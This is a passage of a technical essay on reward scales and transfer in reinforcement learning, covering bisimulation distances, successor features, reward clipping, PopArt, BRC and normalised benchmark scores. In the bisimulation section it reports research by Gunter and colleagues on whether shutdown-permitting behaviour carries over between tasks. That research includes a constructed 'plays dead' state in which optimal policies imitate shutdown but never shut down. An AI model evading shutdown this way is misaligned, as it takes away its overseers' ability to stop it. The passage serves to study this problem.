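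$$|h\,R_1(s_1,a)-(1-h)\,R_2(s_2,a)|$$

and choosing the $h$ that makes the two tasks line up best. To judge this, they match each state with its nearest counterpart in the other task and look at the worst match. In the corridors, the best $h$ is 50/51. Both rewards for arriving then become 50/51, and every state is at distance zero from its counterpart.

The search fails when the best $h$ is 0 or 1. Suppose one endless task gives a reward of 1 on every step and another gives a reward of −50 on every step. After scaling, their rewards differ by $h + 50(1-h)$, which is smallest at $h = 1$. At that value, the search compares the first task with a version of the second whose rewards are all 0. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no meaningful comparison in such cases.

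Even when the search succeeds, its exchange rate rests on the assumption that an arrival in A is worth the same as an arrival in B. That assumption is suitable for judging whether the corridors work the same way, but not for deciding which delivery should come first.

Scaling also doesn't remove the effect of shaping. When task A is shaped with potentials of 0, 0.5 and 1, the rewards on the three steps to the goal change from 0, 0 and 1 to 0.45, 0.4 and 0. The starting state keeps its value of 0.81 and its best action, but the distance between the original and shaped starting states is 0.162, twice the distance from the original starting state to a finished task. No choice of $h$ brings this distance to zero.

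### What a small distance guarantees

A large distance is compatible with any difference in value, including none, but a small distance guarantees that the optimal values are close if both tasks express their rewards in the same unit. It guarantees less about behaviour. This matters for Gunter and colleagues, who wanted to know whether an agent that lets people shut it down in one setting will still do so in a similar one.

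The main theorem applies when every nearly optimal policy in the first task reaches a shutdown state within $N$ steps on average. If no other state is very close to shutdown, then in a second task close enough to the first, policies that are nearly optimal by a stricter standard reach shutdown within $N + 1$ steps.

The result fails without that condition. Gunter and colleagues construct a state where an agent "plays dead": it stays put, collects a tiny reward, and has a tiny chance on each step of returning to activity. This state's distance from real shutdown is almost zero, yet all nearly optimal policies go there and never shut down. Multiplying the second task's rewards by 100 could also make the distance too large for the theorem to apply, even though the agent would behave just as before.

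The distance also pairs actions by name and takes the worst mismatch over all of them. If a second corridor is the mirror image of the first, "left" in one does what "right" does in the other, so corresponding states can be far apart under this distance. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes this problem and cites earlier evidence from Castro and Precup that the distance's pessimism made it a poor guide for transferring policies. It instead compares states only under the actions that a given policy takes. *ExTra* (2019) describes a "lax" version of the distance that compares a state and action in one task with a state and a possibly different action in the other. This solves the mirror problem but still subtracts one task's rewards from the other's.

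Computation time is another obstacle. In the worst case that Gunter and colleagues cite, doubling the number of states in both tasks makes the calculation take more than 32 times as long. *MICo* (2021), a paper on sampling-based alternatives that need less computation, also notes that the distance may reveal little about how similar two states are under a policy that isn't optimal.

Tao and colleagues prove that the two-task distance, which still depends on the units of reward, is the same in both directions and that going through a third task never makes it shorter. For tasks with the same states and dynamics, they also give an upper limit that is quick to compute: the largest difference in reward, divided by $1-\gamma$. For tasks A and B this limit is 490, while the largest true distance in the corridor is 49. Their follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision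 Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025), derives limits on how much an agent loses by transferring a policy. These limits are strictly tighter than those that follow from the older single-task distance.

Most current methods use the distance within one task. A neural network learns a compact description of each state, and training moves the gap between two descriptions towards the distance between their states. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that even within one task, the size of the rewards limits both the distances and the resulting errors in value. Some methods measure the gap by the angle between descriptions, which has a maximum, and badly scaled rewards can make the descriptions of different states collapse into one. Zang and colleagues therefore normalise the differences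 in reward.

There is also no agreed way to set the weights on rewards and next states. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to fixing them in advance because the relative importance of rewards and next states varies between tasks and during training. They let the weights adapt instead. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) still defines the distance with a free positive weight on rewards. Multiplying that weight by 50 has the same effect as multiplying all the rewards by 50, so adjusting the weight can correct the unit of both tasks together but not the ratio between their units.

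### Features with the same meaning, rewards for the same events

Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, argue that a robot's tasks are related because the same robot faces them with the same sensors. These shared sensors may be a better starting point than measuring a distance between two arbitrary tasks. In their example, a robot searches two buildings for an object that gives off heat. It may plan with a separate map of each building, and places on one map need not correspond to places on the other. But its temperature gauge works the same way in both, so the robot can learn in the first building that a high reading means the object is near.

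Konidaris and colleagues define a *sensor* as a function that takes any task in a family and any state of that task, and returns a number, such as the distance to the nearest wall. Because every task uses the same function, the number means the same thing in all of them. The sensor readings together form the *agent-space*, while each task's own description of its states, such as a map, is its *problem-space*. Tasks are *related* if they share an agent-space.

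Shared features are enough for transferring some skills, such as walking through an open door, but transferring values also requires comparable rewards. Konidaris and colleagues call related tasks *reward-linked* if the same sensor supplies the reward in all of them, so that finding food, for example, always gives the same reward. They write that if two tasks' rewards come from different sensors, there is no reason to hope that the value functions contain useful information about each other. The rewards may only need to agree approximately.

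Tasks A and B are related, because a sensor for the distance to the goal works in both, but they aren't reward-linked. Task C, which has a single position, one step from the goal, is reward-linked to A because both give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A robot that has learned in task A that "one step from the goal" is worth 1 can correctly use that value in task C.

An agent can carry such knowledge in a function $L$ that predicts value from sensor readings alone. After finishing a task, the agent pairs each state's learned value with the sensor readings there and fits $L$ to the pairs. In a new task, $L$ supplies the starting estimates, which ordinary learning then corrects. Konidaris and colleagues call $L$ a *portable shaping function* because starting from these estimates is equivalent to potential-based shaping with $L$ as the potential. Even a bad $L$ therefore leaves the best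 policy unchanged.

### Beacons and a rod

To test this, Konidaris and colleagues had an agent move a rod around obstacles in a square workspace until its tip touched a target. Each action earned a reward of −1, and reaching the target earned 1,000. Five beacons emitted signals that faded with distance, and sensors at the rod's tip measured each signal. The agent trained on small workspaces of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units and then attempted one of 40 by 40, where the shortest solution took 69 steps. It kept only $L$ between tasks.

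In the first experiment, one beacon always stood on the target and the others stood at random. Without practice, the agent needed more than 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time. One practice task reduced this to at most slightly over 70,000, and six reduced it to between 20,000 and 40,000, depending on the size of the practice tasks and the form of $L$. When three beacons surrounded the target instead, a single practice task reduced the number of steps to about 25,000 or less.

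Agents with a learned $L$ had an advantage only in the early attempts. They took slightly longer to settle on a good solution than agents whose estimates all started at zero, probably because they had to unlearn values that were too high. The values from the practice tasks had the right unit but weren't exactly right for the new task.

Konidaris and colleagues then moved a single beacon away from the target by varying amounts, from 0 (on the target) to 1 (a random place). When the beacon was equally unreliable during practice and the test, practice helped up to a level of about 0.6. When the beacon was on the target during practice but not during the test, practice helped only below 0.5. If the beacon was random in the test, the agent could take nearly four times as long to reach the target as one with no practice, and more practice made this worse, because the agent had learned to rely on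 the beacon. Unless the beacon was completely random, though, agents trained this way needed only a few attempts to overtake those that had learned from scratch.

All of these tasks had the same rewards, so the experiments test how much the features can change in meaning between tasks, but not what happens when the rewards differ. If the reward for reaching the target in the test task had been 20 instead of 1,000, even a perfect beacon would have given starting estimates that were far too high.

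### Keepaway

Konidaris and colleagues also used Keepaway, a simulated football game in which keepers try to hold the ball while takers try to win it. Success in every version means keeping the ball for longer. The versions differ in the number of players, so the smaller games lack some of the larger games' features. Konidaris and colleagues gave these missing features values that made the absent players irrelevant, for instance by placing absent takers as far away as possible.

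The table gives averages over 20 runs, in hours of simulated play. "3v2" means three keepers against two takers, and the target is a fixed average time in possession.

| Game to learn | Practice beforehand | Hours of practice | Hours to reach the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4v3 | None | 0 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| 4v3 | 5,000 rounds of 3v2 | 14.76 | 1.42 | 16.18 |
| 5v4 | None | 0 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
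| 5v4 | 1,000 rounds of 3v2 | 1.82 | 3.98 | 5.80 |
| 5v4 | 5,000 rounds of 3v2 | 14.76 | 3.92 | 18.68 |
| 5v4 | 250 rounds of 4v3 | 0.44 | 6.13 | 6.57 |

Long practice in an easier game made the harder game much quicker to learn. With practice time included, only moderate amounts of practice saved time, and only for 5v4. For 4v3, the total time was never lower than when learning from scratch, and agents that practiced 50 rounds of 3v2 were slightly slower, at 5.78 hours.

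Values in the same unit can still differ between tasks. The target was 12.5 seconds of possession in 3v2 but 8.5 in 5v4, since the ball is harder to keep with more players around. A value learned in 3v2 is therefore likely to be too optimistic in 5v4, but it is still a useful starting point because both values estimate possession time.

### Separating what happens from what it pays

Reward-linked tasks keep the rewards the same and let the environment vary. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do the opposite. Their tasks share an environment and a discount factor and differ only in their rewards. They write the expected reward for a step as a weighted sum of features:

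$$r = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

Each feature φ (phi) records something that happened, such as a delivery, and each weight $w$ is what the task pays for it. The features are the same in every task, and only the weights change. The *successor features* ψ (psi) of an action are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a policy π:

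$$\psi^\pi_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_i(t{+}1)+\gamma\,\phi_i(t{+}2)+\gamma^2\phi_i(t{+}3)+\dots\big]$$

The expected return of the action is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = w_1\psi^\pi_1(s,a) + w_2\psi^\pi_2(s,a) + \dots$$

In the corridor, a single feature is enough. It is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. For a robot three steps away that walks straight to the goal, the successor feature is 0.81. Task A has a weight of 1 and task B a weight of 50, so the state's value is 0.81 in A and 40.5 in B. The values differ only because the weights do. The successor feature is the same in both tasks because it describes what the robot will do and when.

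A robot that has stored its successor features can therefore evaluate an old policy in a new task without running it there. It needs only the new weights, which it can estimate by fitting the rewards it receives to the features. But the successor features depend on the environment. If a locked door keeps the robot from the goal, the true successor feature for the goal drops from 0.81 to zero, regardless of the reward.

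### When taking the maximum is legitimate

An agent that has stored several old policies can evaluate all of them in the new task and, in each state, take the action with the highest expected return under any of them. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. Although the policies come from tasks with different rewards, their expected returns are comparable because they are all calculated using the new task's reward.

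For example, a robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a post tray at the left end and two steps from a medicine cabinet at the right end. It can make one delivery at each. In one old task, the reward was 1 for post and 0 for medicine, and the robot learned to go left. In another, the reward was 50 for medicine and 0 for post, and it learned to go right. In a new task, the reward is 3 for post and 1 for medicine.

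| Old policy | Successor feature for post | Successor feature for medicine | Value in its old task | Value in the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.9 | 45 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |

Choosing the larger of the two old values would send the robot right, because an earlier designer happened to set the reward for medicine at 50. Generalised policy improvement compares 2.43 with 0.9 and sends the robot left. Both numbers measure how much of the new task's reward a policy would collect. The comparison is therefore between two policies within one task, and the unit of reward doesn't affect the choice.

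The combined policy can also do better than every old one. Once the robot has delivered the post, going left earns nothing more, but the medicine cabinet is five steps to the right, so the robot turns round and makes the second delivery. Neither old policy would have made both deliveries, and the second raises the value of the robot's starting state from 2.43 to about 2.91.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy never does worse than the best of the old ones if the recomputed values are exact. If each may be off by up to ε (epsilon), the guarantee weakens by at most

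$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 20ε when γ is 0.9.

A second theorem limits how far the combined policy falls short of the best possible one. Leaving errors aside, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the features and the last factor is the distance from the new weights to the closest old ones. An agent should do well in a task if it has already solved one with similar weights.

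This limit again depends on the units of reward. Suppose the robot knows only task A, with a weight of 1, and now faces task B, with a weight of 50. The formula allows a shortfall of up to 20 × 1 × 49 = 980, although nothing in task B is worth more than 50 and A's policy is already perfect there. This case is easy to fix because rescaling A's rewards leaves its policy optimal. Replacing A's weight of 1 with 50 before measuring the distance reduces the limit to zero.

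### Experiments and extensions

In Barreto and colleagues' main experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal, picking up objects of three kinds on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the rewards for the three kinds were redrawn at random between −1 and 1, making a sequence of 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of one that reused old policies by an earlier method. That second agent earned about twice as much as one using standard *Q-learning*, which learns the expected return of each action.

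Agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks seemed to reach good performance sooner than an agent supplied with features that predicted the rewards perfectly. Barreto and colleagues suspect the learned features helped because they were active almost everywhere, whereas the supplied ones were mostly zero.

A second experiment used a simulated arm with two joints and 12 target positions. The agent trained on only four of them, but successor features let it reuse its policies across targets. While it was learning one target, its performance on the others improved too, including the eight it never trained on. Comparing its success across targets still required reference points. To show the results together, Barreto and colleagues rescaled each task's return, setting 0 to the average of an untrained agent and 1 to what a standard deep learning agent achieved after training on that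 task alone.

The original theory assumed that the same features could express every task's reward exactly. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*. When the features can't express a reward, the agent uses the closest one they can express, and the limit on the shortfall gains a term for the largest difference between the two rewards. They also use the rewards of earlier tasks as the features. In the corridor, task A's reward would be the feature and task B's weight would be 50, which only converts one designer's numbers into another's. Barreto and colleagues report that the method produced good policies for new tasks almost immediately in a three-dimensional environment seen through a first-person camera.

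Later researchers have refined the ideas introduced in these papers and in that of Konidaris and colleagues. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 method by Kim and colleagues that computes lower and upper limits for the new task's optimal values and keeps generalised policy improvement within them, which made transfer more successful. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a representation related to successor features that accounts for rewards as well as dynamics. It contrasts both with bisimulation-based representations, which place similar states close together but don't encode where the agent will go, and so can't support planning in the same way.

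Adamczyk and colleagues use the old tasks' values unchanged, which works if the new task's reward is an explicit function of the old rewards. If the new reward at each step is the larger of two old rewards, the new task's optimal value is at least the larger of the two old values. If the new reward is the sum of the two, the optimal value is at most the sum of the old values.

In the corridor with the post tray and the medicine cabinet, both rules apply to the same new task, which pays 1 for post and 50 for medicine. Its value at the start must therefore lie between 45 and 45.81. Delivering the medicine first and then the post gives the true value, about 45.53. No rescoring is necessary here because the new task uses the old rewards unchanged, but it also keeps their units. If somebody had earlier divided the medicine task's rewards by 100, the combined task would pay 0.5 for medicine and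 1 for post, and the best policy would be to deliver the post first.

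## What does normalising rewards achieve, and what does it lose?

The unit of a task's rewards does not change the best behaviour, but it greatly affects learning when one neural network learns several tasks. *Normalisation* rescales each task's rewards, returns or values using statistics or reference points from that task. Researchers mostly use it to keep the tasks with the largest numbers from dominating training. It also makes values from different tasks appear to share a scale, so it is tempting to compare them.

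### Why large returns take over a shared network

Suppose one network learns tasks A and B, the two corridors that pay 1 and 50 for reaching the goal. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, studied this kind of training with an *actor-critic* algorithm. One part of the network produces the policy π, and another estimates the value $v(s)$ of each state. The algorithm compares the return $G$ that followed a state with the estimate, then adjusts the parameters of the value estimate (θ) and of the policy (η):

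$$\Delta\theta \propto (G - v(s))\,\nabla_\theta v(s) \qquad\qquad \Delta\eta \propto (G - v(s))\,\nabla_\eta \log \pi(a|s)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that would raise the estimate or make the chosen action more likely. The size of both updates depends on $G - v(s)$, so they grow in proportion to the returns.

An untrained network estimates values near zero. When the robot first walks straight to the goal from three steps away, $G - v(s)$ is about 0.81 in task A and 40.5 in task B, so the same experience changes the network fifty times as much in task B. Later in training, a 2 per cent error in the value of B's starting state is as large as the error from still estimating A's at zero. A network with limited capacity will therefore fit task B's values first.

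Giving every task rewards of a similar size doesn't make their returns similar, because returns also depend on when and how often rewards arrive. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step gives a return of 100, while a single reward of 1 on the hundredth step gives 0.37. Returns also rise as the agent improves. Hessel and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can set the right scale for each task before training begins.

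### Clipping rewards

A common remedy is *reward clipping*, which limits every reward to a fixed range, usually −1 to 1. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) reports that rewards in the video game Ms. Pac-Man range from 10 for a small pellet to 5,000 for a moving banana. After clipping, both give a reward of 1, so the agent would choose two pellets over one banana, although the banana is worth 250 times as many points as the two pellets together. Hessel and colleagues note that when no reward is negative, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it gets a reward instead of how much it collects.

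Clipping can also change how much risk an agent accepts. In the driving example with returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −1,000 for a crash, driving is better only if a safe trip is about 99 per cent likely. If each outcome comes as a single reward, clipping turns the three numbers into 1, 0 and −1, and the threshold drops to 50 per cent.

Clipping may still work well in games where collecting rewards frequently also leads to a high score. But it doesn't fully balance the tasks, because the returns of 100 and 0.37 both come from rewards of 1, which clipping leaves unchanged.

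Fatemi and Tavakoli keep the designer's objective but change how the agent stores its value estimates. For example, the agent can learn the logarithm of a value and convert it back to choose an action. But averaging the logarithms of different outcomes can lead to bad choices. Suppose one action always returns 10, and another returns 1 or 100 with equal probability. The second is worth 50.5 on average, but its base-10 logarithms average 1, which converts back to 10, so the two actions look equally good. To avoid this, the algorithm averages over chance outcomes in the original units before it takes the logarithm.

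Fatemi and Tavakoli also split rewards by size into separate channels. If rewards go up to 100, a reward of 50 enters the channel for large rewards as 0.5, and the agent multiplies that channel by 100 when it adds the channels up. Each channel then only has to handle rewards between 0 and 1. They warn that a small error in a channel with a large multiplier can outweigh the other channels, and that one channel's value means nothing on its own. Splitting rewards makes learning easier, but it doesn't help compare values between tasks, because the agent converts everything back to each task's original unit.

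### PopArt

PopArt is a method that van Hasselt and others introduced in 2016 for single tasks and that Hessel and colleagues extended to many. It leaves the rewards alone and normalises the values instead. The value estimate has two parts:

$$v(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu, \qquad n(s) = w \cdot f(s) + b$$

Here $n(s)$ is the normalised value, $f(s)$ is the network's internal description of the state, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset of the last layer. The numbers μ (mu) and σ (sigma) track the mean and the spread of the returns so far:

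$$\mu_t = (1-\beta)\,\mu_{t-1} + \beta G_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta)\,\nu_{t-1} + \beta G_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{\nu_t - \mu_t^2}$$

The constant β determines how quickly old returns stop counting. Training then uses normalised returns:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Big(\frac{G-\mu}{\sigma} - n(s)\Big)\nabla_\theta n(s) \qquad\qquad \Delta\eta \propto \Big(\frac{G-\mu}{\sigma} - n(s)\Big)\nabla_\eta \log\pi(a|s)$$

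The expression in the large brackets equals $(G - v(s))/\sigma$, because μ cancels. $G - v(s)$ is an estimate of the chosen action's advantage, so PopArt in effect divides a task's advantages by the spread of its returns. If a designer divides all of task B's rewards by 100, σ shrinks by the same factor and the updates stay the same. PopArt also preserves the trade-offs within a task, so a banana is still worth 500 pellets.

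Changing μ and σ during training creates a new problem. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and a state's normalised value is 0.4, so that its value is 5 × 0.4 + 10 = 12. If better play raises μ to 20 and σ to 10, the estimate jumps to 24, although the network has learned nothing new about that state. PopArt prevents this by correcting the last layer whenever μ and σ change to μ′ and σ′:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

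In the example, the normalised value becomes −0.8, so the unnormalised value is still 10 × (−0.8) + 20 = 12. The correction leaves every unnormalised estimate unchanged.

With several tasks, each has its own μ, σ and last layer for the value estimate, and the tasks share everything else. The policy gets no task label, so it has to identify the game from the screen. It doesn't need the value estimates after training.

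### Atari in 2018

Hessel and colleagues tested PopArt on 57 Atari games by adding it to an existing agent, IMPALA. One network had to learn all the games. To combine scores from different games, they used the *human-normalised score*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random player}}{\text{human player} - \text{random player}}$$

A score of 0 per cent matches random play, and 100 per cent matches the human player. The table gives the median score over the 57 games for two kinds of opening position. The last two rows cover a second benchmark, 30 levels of the three-dimensional environment DeepMind Lab, and give the mean score with each level capped at 100 per cent.

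| Benchmark | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards, random starts | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, clipped rewards, human starts | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Atari, original rewards, random starts | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Atari, original rewards, human starts | 1.0% | 93.7% |
| DeepMind Lab, training levels | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DeepMind Lab, including test levels | 58.4% | 72.8% |

With the original rewards, the agent without PopArt learned nothing on at least half of the games, probably because reward scales differed so much between games. PopArt's running mean went above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling. A third agent, which had a separate value output for each game but no normalisation, did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so PopArt's improvement didn't come from the extra outputs.

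In 2018, Hessel and colleagues believed this was the first single agent to exceed median human performance on the whole set. The result is strong evidence that differences in reward scale had been holding multi-task learning back. However, a median above 100 per cent doesn't mean the agent beat the human player at every game.

### Dividing by the largest return so far

A later method, BRC, normalises rewards differently and relies on it less. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, keep a record for each task of the largest return the agent has ever had from any state, ignoring the sign. If this record is $\bar{G}$, the agent learns from

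$$r' = \frac{10\,r}{\bar{G} + \lambda}$$

where λ (lambda) makes room for the bonus that some of their agents get for acting randomly. Ignoring λ, the reward for arriving becomes 10 in both corridors, because the record is 1 in task A and 50 in task B. In a task with nothing but penalties, the record is the agent's worst return, not its best. It also never goes down, so a single freak return of 1,000 in a task that normally gives 10 would squeeze the normal returns to a hundredth of the scale.

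BRC needs a bounded scale because it treats value learning as classification. The network assigns a probability to each of 101 evenly spaced values from −10 to 10, and training moves probability towards the values that match the observed returns. The error signal for each output is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1 however large the return is, whereas with the usual squared error it would grow with the return.

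On nine tasks with a simulated humanoid, normalising rewards and training with a squared error only partly evened out the learning signals between tasks, and classification evened them out further. But BRC's success came more from its much larger value network than from this balancing. Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of three components: the larger network, classification with normalised rewards, and a learned code that identifies the task. When they averaged each component's contribution over all the combinations, the larger network accounted for 62 per cent of the improvement.

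BRC's experiments cover 283 tasks from five collections, including robot arms, humanoids, a simulated hand and Atari games. Nauman and colleagues trained separate agents for different groups of tasks, and used some tasks only to test transfer. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, one multi-task agent reached the final performance of the best single-task agents with a fortieth of the updates.

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for controlling humanoids that does not normalise rewards. Its agent learns a model of how the robot's body responds to actions and uses it to plan ahead. The agent predicts both rewards and values by classification, which is meant to make the learning signal insensitive to their scale. In experiments limited to a million steps, it solved the task or matched the best known result on 7 of 9 tasks without hand control and 10 of 14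 with it.

We can't yet conclude that normalisation is no longer necessary. Liu and colleagues don't report a direct comparison with and without reward normalisation, and their planner still rescales its estimates to between 0 and 1 when it compares actions. This rescaling is harmless because all the estimates belong to the same task. Each task also has its own store of experience, which keeps any task from crowding out the others' data. Removing these separate stores hurt performance more than any other change they tested. The tasks weren't a demanding test of differences in reward scale either. In the reference scores that Nauman and colleagues give for this benchmark, the return that counts as success is between 700 and 1,200 for all nine tasks without hand control, a much smaller spread than in Atari. Among the 14 harder tasks, reaching is an outlier at 12,000.

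### What carries over to new tasks

If a shared network learns something general, the network should help with tasks it has never seen. Nauman and colleagues tested this by starting a new agent with the trained multi-task network and training it further on one new task. It learned faster than an agent that started from scratch. It also beat a fresh agent that had access to all the old experience but not to the trained network, so the benefit came from what the network had learned and not just from more data.

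In another experiment, agents trained on either three or six humanoid tasks and then moved on to running, jumping hurdles and walking through a maze. Agents that had practised more tasks did better on the new ones, and so did agents with larger networks.

After the simulated hand had learned to manipulate 85 objects, its network was frozen and tested on 29 new ones, with only the task code allowed to change. Picking the best of the 85 old codes took just 300 steps of experience and gave a success rate of over 90 per cent. Even a randomly chosen old code gave satisfactory results.

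These experiments show that a network can share useful features across tasks whose original rewards differ in scale, but not that it can share values. In the first two experiments, the agent kept learning from the new task's rewards, so it could correct any wrong values. In the experiment with the frozen network, all the tasks used the same hand and rewarded only success, so they were probably reward-linked even before normalisation. The codes the network learned for a mixed set of robots also clustered by body type, which suggests that much of what tasks share is how a body moves.

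Nauman and colleagues concede that they can't yet tell when tasks will help each other. Tasks with the same body usually helped each other. When the bodies differed, some sets of tasks showed a benefit, while learning was slightly slower on the others.

### What a normalised value means

PopArt's normalised value measures how far a state's value lies above or below the average return this agent has recently had in the task, in units of the usual spread of returns. BRC's normalised value compares the state's value with the agent's record in the task. Both numbers depend on what else has happened in the task, which may have nothing to do with the state.

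In task A, the state three steps from the goal has a value of 0.81. If the robot always starts at the far end of the corridor and walks straight to the goal, a corridor with three positions gives returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with a mean of 0.903 and a spread of 0.078. A corridor with five positions adds returns of 0.656 and 0.729, which lowers the mean to 0.819 and raises the spread to 0.122.

| Reference | Normalised value, three steps from the goal |
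|---|---|
| Mean and spread, corridor with three positions | −1.20 |
| Mean and spread, corridor with five positions | −0.07 |
| Largest return so far, which is 1 | 0.81 |
| Largest return so far, after a freak return of 10 | 0.081 |

The robot is in the same place, does the same thing and gets the same reward in every row. Multiplying all the rewards by 50 wouldn't change any of these numbers, so two corridors with different reward scales now get identical values, provided they have the same layout and the same history.

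Researchers compare agents using scores with similar reference points, usually a random policy and an expert. Suppose a robot in task A waits one step and then walks to the goal, for a return of 0.729. It scores 90 per cent if the reference points are a robot that never arrives (0) and one that walks straight there (0.81). If the lower reference is instead a robot that stands still half the time, with a return of about 0.609, the first robot scores 60 per cent.

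This choice affects how close an agent appears to be to success. On the humanoid benchmark, success means a return of 700 for both walking and crawling, but a random policy gets about 2 for walking and 273 for crawling. If returns are divided by 700, an agent with a return of 350 is halfway to success in both tasks. If the random policy's return is first subtracted from both the agent's return and 700, the agent is still about halfway in walking but only 18 per cent of the way in crawling. Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use only one reference point. They compare returns from small grid worlds with the highest reward achievable in each one, which requires knowing that maximum.

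Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, give "cross-task comparability" as a reason for their *expert-normalised score*. A random policy scores 0, and an expert, or the best result of training on that task alone, scores 1,000. The method clips scores outside this range. Agents with the same score on different tasks can still succeed at different rates. One agent scored 670 at picking up and placing a visible cube, and succeeded 55 per cent of the time. Another scored 670 on a version where it first had to clear an obstacle, and succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The score measures return, and an agent can collect some reward without finishing the task.

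Averaging normalised scores also sets how much a point in one task counts relative to a point in another. In the Atari results of Nauman and colleagues, the human player scores 12.1 at Boxing and 69,571 at Private Eye. One point at Boxing therefore counts for roughly as much as 5,750 points at Private Eye, only because of how well that person played.

This exchange rate can affect which agent looks better. BRC's multi-task agent had a mean human-normalised score of 0.849 on 26 Atari games, compared with 0.667 for agents trained on one game each. Yet the multi-task agent had the lower score in 15 of the 26 games, or 14 if the single-task figure for Ms. Pac-Man is a misprint (it is identical to the one for another game). At Boxing, the multi-task agent scored 45.1 and the single-task agent −0.1. This difference accounts for about 0.14 of the gap between the means, or roughly four fifths of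 it. If the human score at Boxing had been higher, the gap would have been much smaller, even with the same agents.

### Balance is not importance

Normalisation gives all tasks a similar influence on learning, as Hessel and colleagues intended. They describe the problem as some tasks having more influence than others that are equally important, so equal importance is an untested assumption of the method. The assumption may be sensible for 57 video games.

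If the designer of task B chose a reward of 50 only to speed up learning, normalising it loses nothing. But if the 50 reflected how much more medicine matters than post, normalising removes that information. A designer who wants to keep it can normalise the rewards for learning and then give each task an explicit weight for importance, but those weights can't be worked out from the normalised rewards.

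Such a weight affects behaviour whenever one policy has to compromise between tasks. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a corridor, has time for only one trip, and can't tell which of two equally common tasks it is in. One task gives a reward of 1 for a delivery to the left, and the other gives 50 for a delivery to the right. With the original rewards, the robot should go right, since that earns 25 on average compared with 0.5 for going left. Dividing each task's rewards by its largest return makes the two deliveries worth the same, so going right is no longer better than going left.

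The robot with enough battery for one trip has the same difficulty. If it compares PopArt's normalised values, dividing task B's rewards by 100 no longer changes where it goes, since both starting states have a value of −1.20. But adding two positions to the far end of corridor A would raise the value of A's old starting state to −0.07, and the robot would go there even though the trip and the delivery would be unchanged. Some theorists defend a particular normalisation as the fair way to convert between scales, but their case requires arguments about fairness as well as statistics about returns.

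### People who learn on relative scales

People seem to normalise rewards too, and psychologists have measured what they gain and lose by it. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) describes the typical experiment. Participants first learn about the options by choosing repeatedly between A and B in one context and between C and D in another. In a second phase, they choose for the first time between options from different contexts, such as A and C.

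Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, attribute the results of such an experiment to two adjustments. *Reference-point centring* moves the zero point, so that people judge an outcome by whether it is good or bad for its context. *Range adaptation* changes the unit, so that the distance between the worst and the best outcome counts the same in every context. A fully adapted person would learn

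$$\frac{\text{outcome} - \text{worst outcome in the context}}{\text{best outcome in the context} - \text{worst outcome in the context}}$$

This resembles what μ and σ do in PopArt. According to Bavard and colleagues, the adjustments improve learning but also lead to irrational preferences.

A made-up example shows where both effects could come from. One context pays 1 euro or nothing, and the other pays 10 cents or nothing. In each, the better option wins 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent, so the average difference between them is 50 cents in the first context and 5 cents in the second. If people choose according to the formula for noisy comparisons, with a reliability β of 5 per euro, they pick the better option about 92 per cent of the time in the first context but only 56 per cent in the second. If they rescale the rewards in each context to run from 0 to 1, the average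 difference is 0.5 in both, and they do equally well.

Rescaling leads people to choose badly between the worse option from the euro context and the better option from the cent context. The first is worth 25 cents on average and the second 7.5 cents. Their rescaled values are 0.25 and 0.75, so a fully adapted person would usually choose the second and give up more than two thirds of the money.

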